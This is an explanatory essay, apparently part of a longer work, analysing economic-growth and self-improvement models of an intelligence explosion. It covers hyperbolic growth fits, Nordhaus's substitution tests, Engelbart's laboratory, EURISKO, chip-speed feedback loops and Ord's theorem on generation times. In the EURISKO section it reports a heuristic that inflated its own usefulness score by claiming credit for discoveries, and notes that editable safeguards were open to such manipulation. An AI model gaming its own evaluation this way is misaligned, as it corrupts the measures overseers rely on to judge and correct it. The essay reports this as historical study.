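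He also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and comparing the next observation with the simulated range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and four observations since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles, and each would be unrelated to the last. Instead, fast and slow growth seem to come in long spells. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?* estimates that allowing for this would delay the predicted explosion by at least 20 to 40 years, because the world is in a slow spell.

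Roodman does not treat 2047 as a forecast. Like Sandberg, he reads the infinity as a sign that some other factor must take over, and he adds that the economy is unstable. When his model included natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He thinks AI is the most plausible way the old pattern could continue.

He took the curve seriously because ordinary growth theory can produce it. Suppose an economy makes one unit of output a year and invests enough over a generation to double its labour, capital and skills. That doubles output, and if research also doubles the productivity of those inputs, output rises to four. Investment is now four times as large, so over the next generation each input triples, and so does technology. Output rises ninefold, to 36. Textbook models in the tradition of the economist Robert Solow avoid this result because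 they assume that technology and labour grow at rates unaffected by output.

### One record, several curves

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, disputed the claim that growth accelerated continuously. He concluded that the evidence gives at least as much support to a single rise in growth in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Most of the early figures hardly count as data, and as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

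A modest error in the population estimates can undo the pattern of accelerating growth. In Kremer's table, population grows from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth averages 0.037 per cent a year in the first period and 0.061 per cent in the second, which looks like acceleration. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50 per cent higher, at 255 million, the rates become 0.042 and 0.034 per cent, and growth slows down. Slate Star Codex's *1960* suggests that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted a singularity in the early twenty-first century, but the figures for that period can't support such an exact claim.

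The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this criticism in a reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. But discarding them also removes evidence against acceleration, and growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. A series of exponentials needs more adjustable parameters and, in his view, fits that later period badly. Roodman added that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to size (p = 2), when any p above 1 leads to a singularity. Both points are fair, but the early figures are still unreliable.

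Even accurate population data would not determine which curve to extrapolate. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a hyperbola reaching infinity around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, also fits reasonably well by eye. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a limit to growth and also gets a reasonable fit. The same data are therefore compatible with infinity in 2026, infinity in 2100 and a population that levels off. To choose between them, a forecaster has to say what made population grow and whether it will keep doing so. In 1960, for example, someone could have rejected the 2026 curve by predicting that richer people would have fewer children.

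### Workers that output can buy

In Kremer's account, higher output supported a larger population, which produced more ideas and so raised output further. This loop broke because additional output stopped leading to additional people. Tom Davidson argued in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that AI could restore it. If AI systems can do the work of researchers and other workers, an economy can enlarge its workforce by building computers, and the resulting ideas raise output and allow it to build more AI systems. Davidson defines explosive growth as world product rising by more than 30 per cent a year, which means doubling in under three years.

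Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They added that the AI workforce could expand quickly, and that automating many tasks in a short period would itself raise output sharply. They examined nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can substitute broadly for human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

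Kremer's equations show why the link from output to population matters so much. The economist Charles Jones had pointed out that productivity growth did not rise after the Second World War, although population did, and proposed that technology gets harder to improve as it advances. Kremer built this into his model. With one set of research parameters, the model gives hyperbolic growth when output determines population, and steady productivity growth of 2 per cent a year when population grows by 1 per cent a year regardless of output. We would therefore expect the steady growth of recent decades whether or not AI labour would restore hyperbolic growth.

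The fall in fertility also has no obvious machine counterpart, since companies that get richer tend to buy more computers. But governments could restrict the building of computers, and a shortage of sites or electricity could slow it.

### Nordhaus's tests

AI labour can play this role only if it can replace scarce inputs. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) centres on whether it can. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, but production also needs labour, energy and materials, and people need goods such as food that computing cannot replace.

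Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of information halves relative to other inputs. Firms then spend a larger share of their money on information if the elasticity is above 1, and a smaller share if it is below 1. At an elasticity of 1.25, they use about 2.4 times as much information relative to everything else. The fast-improving input gradually comes to dominate production, and growth accelerates. At an elasticity of 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much, and further progress in computing matters less and less.

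Nordhaus first looked at consumers, using US spending on 89 categories of goods and services since 1929. Categories whose prices fell tended to lose their share of spending, which indicates an elasticity below 1. He then looked for signs that capital was taking over production. *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises six tests:

| Measure | If a singularity were near | Observed trend |
|---|---|---|
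| Productivity growth | Speeding up | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Approaching 100% | Rising, but about a century away |
| Price of capital goods | Falling fast | Falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rising | Slowly falling |
| Information's share of capital | Becoming dominant | Rising, but more than a century away |
| Wage growth | Speeding up | Slowing |

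In *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that four of the six estimates have the wrong sign. The tests are good evidence that no singularity was under way when Nordhaus wrote, but weaker evidence about later decades. The figures of a century or more come from extending the slow drift of two shares linearly, which is curve extrapolation inside a process model. They also reflect how well the information technology of the time could replace labour. An AI system that can do most jobs would change that elasticity of substitution, and the old shares would not have predicted the change.

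### The knife-edge objection

Growth models often have a critical value, like Nordhaus's dividing line at 1, that separates explosive growth from non-explosive growth. One objection is therefore that explosive results depend on parameters nobody can measure accurately enough.

In a simplified model of AI labour, let b be the share of output due to inputs that investment cannot increase, such as land, and let q be the number of times technology eventually doubles when research effort doubles. If the economy doubles its machines and AI workers, output doubles 1 − b times directly and q times through better technology. Growth is explosive if the total exceeds 1, which happens when q is larger than b. Kremer uses a land share of a third in one calculation and a tenth in another. With q at 0.2, growth is explosive if land's share is a tenth but not if it is a third.

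Davidson replied that steady exponential growth is the real knife-edge case, since it needs an exact value of p, while a whole range of values gives an explosion. He is right, although another range gives growth that gradually slows. A p slightly above 1 also makes little difference at first. If an economy starts out growing at 3 per cent a year and p is 1.1, the formula doesn't reach infinity for 333 years. A small error in p therefore doesn't invalidate a forecast for this century, but an explosion within a few decades needs either a p well above 1 or much faster initial growth.

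Kremer's post-war parameters imply a q of 2, far above either land share. He obtained it by assuming that productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, so the figure is rough. The reply is also weaker if scarce inputs are hard to replace. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarce inputs' share of output rises towards 100 per cent as machines multiply, which pushes b towards 1. Growth can then explode only if q is above 1 and research makes land, energy and materials, as well as computers, more productive.

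## Engelbart's laboratory and EURISKO

Douglas Engelbart's computer laboratory in the 1960s and Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO, from around 1980, were both meant to speed up their own improvement. Neither led to an intelligence explosion, and when Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate in 2008, they disagreed about why. Hanson treated Engelbart's laboratory as one of many toolmakers that never pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky examined how each system's output fed back into its own improvement and concluded that the feedback in both was too weak to cause an explosion.

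### UberTool

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. In his terms, one tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. These links can form a loop, and if the loop is short and the aid is strong, all the tools in it may improve quickly together. Most such bursts soon die out. Hanson counts at most three in history that changed the growth rate of the world economy.

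UberTool plans to start another. It would sell a few minor patents, keep its main improvements secret and use them to make its own developers more productive, until its costs were so low that it could dominate most industries. The potential gains are so large that even a tiny chance of success might attract an investor. Hanson asked what evidence would show that UberTool had even that chance.

Engelbart's laboratory was the nearest real case he knew. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's research office, Engelbart (1962) proposed using computers for "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". His team at the Stanford Research Institute built such a system and used it for their own development work, so that each improvement would help with the next. Engelbart called this bootstrapping. In 1968 the team demonstrated a working system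 with a mouse, hypertext, interactive text and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration showed that Engelbart had foreseen what useful computer tools would look like, but not that the tools made his team much faster at building the next ones. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

Hanson inferred that a few key insights are not enough. Engelbart had the right ones years before others, yet his tools did not seem to make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He asked why a single AI mind, or a small team of them, should succeed where UberTool would fail.

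### Tools that left the designers unchanged

Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". If Engelbart expected his system to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort goes into dealing with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 per cent. Most of the work of writing is thinking up good sentences and arguments, and word processors don't change the brain processes that do it. The same applies to designing computers, so better tools did little to produce better designers.

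The laboratory was also a small part of a large industry. If a team creates only 1 per cent of the technical progress it uses and gets the rest from chip makers and other laboratories, a 50 per cent boost to its own work speeds up its progress by only 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky made up these figures as illustrations. Hanson objected to another of his illustrative figures, a 10 per cent gain from using a computer, because office workers with modern tools are surely more than 10 per cent more productive than those of 1950. Yudkowsky answered that office work is irrelevant, because only gains that help produce further gains can keep a feedback loop going.

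Both explanations fit Engelbart's case, but they have different implications for AI. If progress depends on thousands of small insights, an AI system that designs as well as a person would face the same obstacle, unless enough copies could run to form a community. If the obstacle was that nobody could improve the designers' brains, an AI system that rewrites its own algorithms would remove it. Engelbart's laboratory can't show which explanation is right, because it never altered its designers' brains. It also doesn't show whether the gains would have faded if the funding had continued.

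### A program that edited its own rules

EURISKO came closer to changing its own designer. Lenat's earlier program AM, from 1976, had found mathematical concepts by modifying short pieces of code, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to try. Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that AM made super-intelligent machines seem close, but that no automated super-mathematicians followed. AM couldn't produce good new heuristics for the fields it opened up, and Lenat built EURISKO to try to fix this.

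Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program stored everything it dealt with, from prime numbers to spaceships, as records of labelled entries called slots. Heuristics were records too, so a rule that could edit a concept could also edit another rule. Each record had a usefulness score, which the program adjusted as results came in.

In one sequence, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record, and a third generalised H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in the test for when it might apply. The new version passed this test much more often than H12 but was truly relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in such tests, became permanent.

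EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat had never played the game. EURISKO simulated battles between fleets, compared winners with losers and turned the differences into design rules, which guided its next designs. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

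These victories owed a lot to loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough crew. The victories also owed a lot to Lenat, who reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of computing, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

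The program was less successful at improving itself. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it produced 11 valuable new heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Its attempts to modify the code that controlled its operation always caused bugs. One heuristic rose almost to the maximum score by adding its name to the list of discoverers of any promising conjecture. Any safeguard that other rules could edit was vulnerable to the same kind of manipulation, so Lenat had to prevent the program from changing a small part of its code.

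### Why EURISKO stalled

Lenat was still optimistic in the 1983 paper and looked forward to the next tournament. According to Yudkowsky, the program then stopped making progress and Lenat couldn't take it any further. Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than humans or natural selection, since its rules could change the rules that changed rules. But it made those changes blindly or by simple procedures. It lacked what he calls insight, which is abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve.

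He explains the stall with the multiplication factor from Fermi's pile, which he uses here for the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. His simplest example is an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, and the extra speed lets it find further savings a fifth as large, and so on. The total gain is 20 + 4 + 0.8 + ..., which never exceeds 25 per cent. In general,

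total gain = first gain / (1 − m)

where m is the multiplication factor. With the same first gain, an m of 0.5 gives 40 per cent, 0.9 gives 200 per cent and 0.99 gives 2,000 per cent. At 1 or above, there is no limit. If EURISKO was below the threshold, its stall doesn't show that a better improver would stall too, just as the early plateaus in Fermi's pile did not show that the neutron count would always level off.

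Yudkowsky expects programmers to improve an AI system until it can make improvements large enough to lead to more. He concludes that a self-improving system will "either flatline or FOOM" ("foom" is his word for an explosive rise), because anything in between would need exactly the right diminishing returns. This is too strong as a claim about growth in general, since any p between 0 and 1 in the growth equation avoids both outcomes. At p = 0.5, a system that starts out improving by 10 per cent a year still becomes 36 times as capable in a century. The sharp divide comes from assuming that m stays fixed. That is reasonable for neutrons, which are all alike, but Yudkowsky points out that a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

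Lenat drew another lesson, that AI mainly lacked content, so he went on to Cyc, a project to enter a huge body of common-sense knowledge into a computer. Hanson found this view plausible and thought that the builder of EURISKO deserved a hearing. If Lenat was right, redesigning a program's architecture achieves little without the slow work of adding knowledge, and a sudden intelligence explosion is less likely. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc's contents as labels that the program could not connect to anything in the world.

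### Too weak, or out of improvements?

A loop can also stall because the available improvements run out. Lenat suggested that EURISKO did poorly in mathematics because great minds had left little to find there, but that the program's rigid way of representing mathematics might also be to blame. Yudkowsky also gave both kinds of explanation, writing that EURISKO was far weaker than a human designer and had only a limited number of improvements to find.

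It may be impossible to tell from the gains alone whether a loop is using up a limited pool of improvements or each improvement is leading to a smaller one. Suppose the pool holds 40 points of possible improvement and each round finds half of what remains. The gains are 20, 10, 5 and so on. A loop with no limit on what remains to be found has the same gains if the first is 20 and each improvement leads to another half as large. The table shows what happens if somebody then makes the improver stronger, so that each round finds three-quarters of the remaining pool in the first case, or each improvement leads to another three-quarters as large in the second.

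| Round | Limited pool, original improver | Limited pool, stronger improver | Below threshold, original improver | Below threshold, stronger improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.9 | 5 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Eventual total | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

If the pool is limited, a stronger improver reaches the same total sooner. If the system is below the threshold, a stronger improver reaches a higher total, and a strong enough one has no limit. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires comparing how far weaker and stronger improvers get from the same starting point, which a plot of one system's gains against time doesn't show.

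EURISKO's history contains something close to this test. Lenat's early attempts to apply heuristics to other heuristics gave terrible results, because each rule was written as large blocks of code and almost any change broke it. Over six years, he and later the program divided these blocks among many new kinds of slot. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and a high percentage of the changes became useful again. Good improvements had existed all along, but the early program couldn't reach them. This favours the below-threshold explanation for the early failures. It is weaker evidence about the final stall, which came later, and Lenat didn't report the gains from each round that would show how that stall came about.

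### Gains per round in 2026

Many recent self-improving systems resemble Engelbart's laboratory in that their improvements don't make the designer any better. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that repeatedly rewrite their own software while the language model that designs the changes stays fixed.

*CoEvoBench* (2026) measured how much successive rounds add when language models act as researchers and develop AI systems, building each candidate system on earlier work. The researchers could revise a system's harness, the software around its model, and retrain the model. In most runs, the first candidate captured most of the improvement, and later rounds added relatively little, using feedback from earlier ones. After a few quick gains, a long stretch of further work produced only two candidates that beat the best so far. In both cases,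 the researcher had revised the harness and then retrained the model to suit it. Better systems were therefore still possible, but two cases are too few to show how many remained.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that such a loop must run into diminishing returns and can escape them only if the set of changes it can reach grows. Adding agents wouldn't help, because picking the best answer from several only reaches the best single agent's ceiling sooner, as in the limited-pool columns of the table. On a public coding benchmark, they found that the gain from each extra round of revision shrank towards zero. They acknowledge that the tasks left unsolved were also fewer and harder, which would shrink the gains even if the agent revised its work equally well every time. They proposed an experiment to test their argument but did not run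 it.

A fair test of whether a self-improvement loop keeps going has to rule out such effects. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) requires several improvements within one run, since a single good rewrite could be luck. It also gives every agent the same evaluation budget, so that gains from extra computing aren't mistaken for a better algorithm, and checks the gains on tasks that weren't used to choose the changes. These precautions would show whether improvement continues, but if it stops, finding out why would still require repeating the run with a stronger model.

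## Self-improvement through faster chips

Engelbart's laboratory and EURISKO stalled because each round of improvement added too little to the next. A self-improvement loop can also accelerate because its rounds get shorter, even if every round adds the same amount. The usual example is a team of AI researchers who work on improving the computer chips they run on. A faster chip makes them think faster, so they finish the next one sooner.

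### Two years, one year, six months

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a simple version of this example, which he credits to the machine-learning theorist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI researchers running on the latest chips take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total is

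2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The researchers pass every finite speed before the end of the fourth year, so this is a finite-time singularity. Human researchers would manage two doublings in the same time.

Solomonoff's own model is about the cost of computing and doesn't contain this series. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumes that the price of computing halves every four years and that somebody eventually builds a machine about as good at computer science as a person. The field then spends a fixed sum each year on such machines, which join the human researchers. Two equations describe what follows:

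dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending, scaled so that a year's spending at R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price. The constant A is set so that a community that stays at its starting size halves the price of computing power every four years. Once there are as many AI researchers as human ones, the halving time drops to two years.

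With R = 1, the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With R = 0.1 it takes eleven years, and with R = 0.01 about twenty-one and a half years. Cutting the spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because the machines keep getting cheaper.

Solomonoff didn't expect an infinite community, but he thought a hundredfold increase within the eleven years very likely. He also saw that his equations might fail because they assume that a given amount of research always cuts the price by the same percentage. Past price cuts had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His process model therefore relies on extrapolating a past trend.

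Solomonoff's loop adds researchers, while Ord's version makes them faster. The difference matters if researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling their number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, successive doublings take 2 years, 1.4 years, 1 year and so on, and the loop reaches infinity after 6.8 years instead of four. But Solomonoff suspected that a machine n times as large would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts can share everything they know.

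### How much speed-up the loop needs

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce a singularity. He uses W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and first assumes that each unit of knowledge multiplies speed by a constant factor, so V = e^W. If people produce knowledge at a steady pace, the result is Moore's law. If computers produce it at a rate proportional to their speed, V reaches infinity at a finite date.

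He considered V = e^W too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and tried weaker assumptions. They are easiest to compare by how much new knowledge each doubling of speed requires:

- With V = e^W, every doubling needs the same amount of new knowledge, and there is a singularity.
- With V = W², each doubling needs 1.4 times as much as the one before, and there is still a singularity. Moravec had expected this case to be tame.
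- With V = W, each doubling needs twice as much as the one before, and growth is only exponential.

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) confirms that any exponent above 1 gives a singularity. He also finds that the equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. Squaring the logarithmic factor brings the singularity back, so in equations of this kind the range between exponential growth and a singularity is very narrow.

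Moravec's most realistic version lets people and computers work side by side, with computers gradually overtaking:

dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 is the human contribution and V is the computers'. In this version, a forecaster who tracks chip speed would notice the acceleration late. If the original Moore's law doubles speed every two years, speed is only 5 per cent above the old trend about nine years before the singularity, and 14 per cent above it six years before. The computers' contribution to knowledge equals the human one exactly two years before the singularity. A forecaster who measured the computers' share of the research would get a much clearer warning than one who measured chip speed.

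In the mailing-list thread *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns diminish and more computers are harder to coordinate. But Moravec's weaker assumptions already include some diminishing returns, and his model avoids a singularity only if each doubling of speed requires about twice as much new knowledge as the last. Another participant complained that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth.

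### Moore's law and harder research

The history of chip-making gives a rough estimate of how fast improving chips gets harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, the figure Thorstad cites. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, about 21 doublings fit into those 43 years, and each needed about 14 per cent more research than the one before.

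That is far below the 100 per cent that would stop the acceleration. With a constant number of researchers who run on their own chips, doublings would take 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, adding up to 4.7 years instead of four. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chip manufacturer Intel, whose spending and researcher-hours grew exponentially, but more slowly than the power of its chips. As Carl Shulman remarked, Intel "does not employ 343 million people", but it would have had to hire on that scale if it had needed staff in proportion to computing power.

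The 4.7-year estimate treats a researcher who thinks twice as fast as equivalent to two researchers, and assumes difficulty keeps rising at its historical rate. It also leaves out every part of chip-making except research. Even so, the eighteen-fold fall alone is not evidence that a loop of this kind would fizzle out.

### Intel's engineers on Intel's chips

In the December 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky argued that Moore's law is not already such a loop, even though chip engineers use computers. He compared it to a saver who buys one bond and spends the interest. The bond raises the saver's income slightly, but the income doesn't keep growing unless the saver reinvests the interest.

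Yudkowsky proposed a test of whether Intel's loop was strong. Suppose its engineers could use only ten-year-old computers, or received sealed computers from ten years in the future. If the loop were strong, the old computers should greatly slow their progress and the future ones should greatly speed it up. He guessed that a doubling of chip power would take 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the future ones, instead of 18, because computing power wasn't what limited the engineers. The history of science also suggests a weak loop. Hanson's 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?* notes that scientific progress had doubled far more slowly than computing power.

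A commenter called Jed, who said he had run an AI laboratory in Intel's process engineering area, thought Yudkowsky's guess was wrong. Engineers simulate a chip's physics to find the paths that limit its speed, and the quality of the simulation usually depends on their computing power. He estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and improving the process takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which wouldn't speed up. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't realised how heavily Intel relied on physics simulations.

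The loop seems strong in chip design and weaker in manufacturing, though the evidence is one engineer's guess rather than a measurement. Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which depends on manufacturing.

Yudkowsky then changed the example so that the engineers were themselves software, emulated human minds running on Intel's chips. Everyone else in the economy runs on the same chips, and robots speed up to match. Let y be the engineers' subjective time, meaning the amount of time they have experienced. If chip speed grows exponentially with subjective time, and subjective time passes at the speed of the chips, then

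dy/dt = e^y

and y reaches infinity at a finite date. The historical data fit this rule as well as they fit a law based on the calendar, because human engineers experience exactly one year per year.

In this scenario the loop passes Yudkowsky's test. If the engineers receive chips from six doublings ahead, they work 64 times as fast. A problem that would hold up human engineers for ten years would hold up these engineers for about eight weeks. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and said it avoided the more important question of what smarter minds, rather than faster ones, could do. He used it to show how much the shape of a curve can change when the output of a process starts to drive the process.

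### Hanson's economic reply

In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson answered that the model left out standard elements of even the simplest growth models. Economists often represent labour by a single quantity that combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought. A model that includes only speed of thought holds the rest constant.

He also denied that feedback has to produce accelerating growth. Better transport lets people trade over longer distances and specialise more, and some of them specialise in improving transport. The economy is full of loops like this, yet it rarely accelerates for long. He was unimpressed that one could write down equations in which growth explodes. A start-up might find that demand for its product explodes in half the models it tries, but investors would be right to doubt it, since very few companies grow like that.

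Yudkowsky replied that having more researchers is not interchangeable with having faster ones, since nine women can't produce a baby in one month. A laboratory with chips a hundred times as fast could run a hundred times as many researchers, the same researchers a hundred times as fast, or some mixture. It would choose whichever worked best, so the benefit should be at least as large as that of speeding up time a hundredfold. He complained that Hanson's own model of machine intelligence included no minds faster than human ones. Hanson accepted that a reasonable model could treat the speed of researchers differently from their number.

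Yudkowsky has the better argument on this point, because a single quantity called labour can't show how long a round of improvement takes. But his "at least" holds only if everything the researchers need speeds up with them. His scenario assumes this by giving the engineers faster robots and running their customers and investors on the same chips. Hanson's demand for the missing ingredients is fair, and the most important one is factories.

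### Kurzweil and the trend line

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's law past the point where machines overtake people. Yudkowsky recalls asking him about a graph on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, later a thousand brains and later still a billion, all on the same trend. He asked why the trend should keep its slope once there were minds with a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines were what would keep it going.

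Yudkowsky thought this had the causes backwards. Engineers produced Moore's law by solving a series of problems, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. If the engineers think faster, the solutions should come sooner. Kurzweil replied that the problems might get harder as fast as the machines got better at solving them. That would keep the growth rate constant, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. Figures for 1971 to 2014 suggest that the work got about 14 per cent harder with each doubling, while researchers running on the chips would get 100 per cent faster.

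Yudkowsky acknowledges that it would be unfair to judge Kurzweil by an impromptu answer. In *The law of accelerating returns* (2001), Kurzweil criticises people who assume that progress will continue at its current rate. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought long-run data already showed doubly exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises exponentially. In 2003 Kurzweil suggested a mechanism that would produce such growth without a singularity, because he doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. So he had a process model, but he seems to have chosen its equation partly for the result it gave.

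Tim Tyler, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, gave a better defence of the trend line than Kurzweil did. He pointed out that the engineers' brains were the only part of the process that hadn't improved. Better chips helped people all over the world write software and build equipment that Intel then used, so the historical curve already includes some feedback. But a forecaster can't tell from this what the curve will do when the brains start to improve as well.

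Yudkowsky has also used a more extreme thought experiment, a mind that runs a million times as fast as a human brain. It could do 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds. It would be strange to expect engineers who thought that fast to take another 18 months over the next chip just because human engineers had. But the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. Yudkowsky mentions laboratories that synthesise biological molecules to order in 72 hours, and the mind would wait more than 8,000 subjective years for the delivery.

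### Factories and experiments

A modern chip plant costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Engineers also have to make test chips and wait for the results. If the plants and test equipment can't speed up, part of every round of chip improvement takes the same time however fast the engineers think.

The table compares this with the earlier cases, with all times in years. In the last column, each doubling needs one year of thinking, which shrinks as chips get faster, and a fixed year of construction and testing. The one-year figure is illustrative.

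| Doubling | Human engineers | Engineers on their own chips | Same, with 14% harder research each time | Same, with a fixed year of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.06 |
| First ten | 20.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 12.0 |
| All, without end | infinite | 4.0 | 4.7 | infinite |

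Harder research delays the singularity by eight months. A fixed year of physical work prevents it, and progress never becomes more than twice as fast as with human engineers. If only six months were fixed, the limit would be four times as fast.

Yudkowsky allowed for this. He wrote that if the speed of sensors and robotic arms limits research, the equation should use their progress instead of that of chips. That correction is right, but the answer then depends on how quickly robots or some new kind of manufacturing could speed up the physical work. A company could also get more AI labour without waiting for new chips, by buying more existing ones or improving its software, but neither would make this particular loop run faster without limit.

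### Ord's theorem

Ord's paper generalises the effect of a fixed delay, starting from the observation that feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. These steps are short enough to ignore, but a round of AI development can take months or years. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

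The growth equation dA/dt = kA^p leaves generation time out, because it treats every small gain as feeding back instantly. That is why any p above 1 gives a singularity. Ord's alternative lets capability A rise in separate steps, each with its own length. A finite-time singularity then occurs if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds, added up without end, come to a finite total.
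2. Capability eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

Both conditions are necessary. If the rounds don't fit into a finite time, the loop completes only finitely many by any given date, and finitely many finite gains, however large, have a finite sum. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many rounds can't raise it past that ceiling.

An endless series of rounds fits into a finite time only if the rounds shrink fast enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take two years in total. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, because the third and fourth rounds together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on.

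Ord uses two loops to show how sharp the dividing line is. The first has no singularity, even though each round multiplies capability by 2^A, an enormous gain that grows with A itself, because the nth round takes 1/n of a year. The second, whose nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, does have a singularity, even though that round adds only 1/n to capability.

Ruling out a singularity is not a reason to expect slow progress, because this classification is a poor guide to growth over any period that people care about. If both loops start with a capability of 1, the loop without a singularity reaches a 620-digit number in four rounds, or just over two years. The loop with a singularity has reached only about 70 after fifty years, and it doesn't reach infinity until after about a hundred years. Ord acknowledges that his categories describe behaviour in the infinite limit and that real processes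 will hit finite limits first.

The theorem is more useful as a warning about doubling times. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each one-year round squares it, giving 4, 16, 256 and so on. The average doubling time is twelve months in the first year, six in the second and three in the third. Doubling times shrink in the same proportions in Ord's chip example, but there they halve with every doubling. Here they halve only once a year, and there is no singularity because every round still takes a year. Ord gives a similar example in which monthly growth rises from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30. Capability never becomes infinite if that pattern continues, though many economic models would class the growth as hyperbolic.

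Process models have the same difficulty. Finding p above 1 over a limited range is some evidence for an explosion, but whether a singularity occurs depends on gains and generation times throughout the rest of the process. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

### From human speed to machine speed

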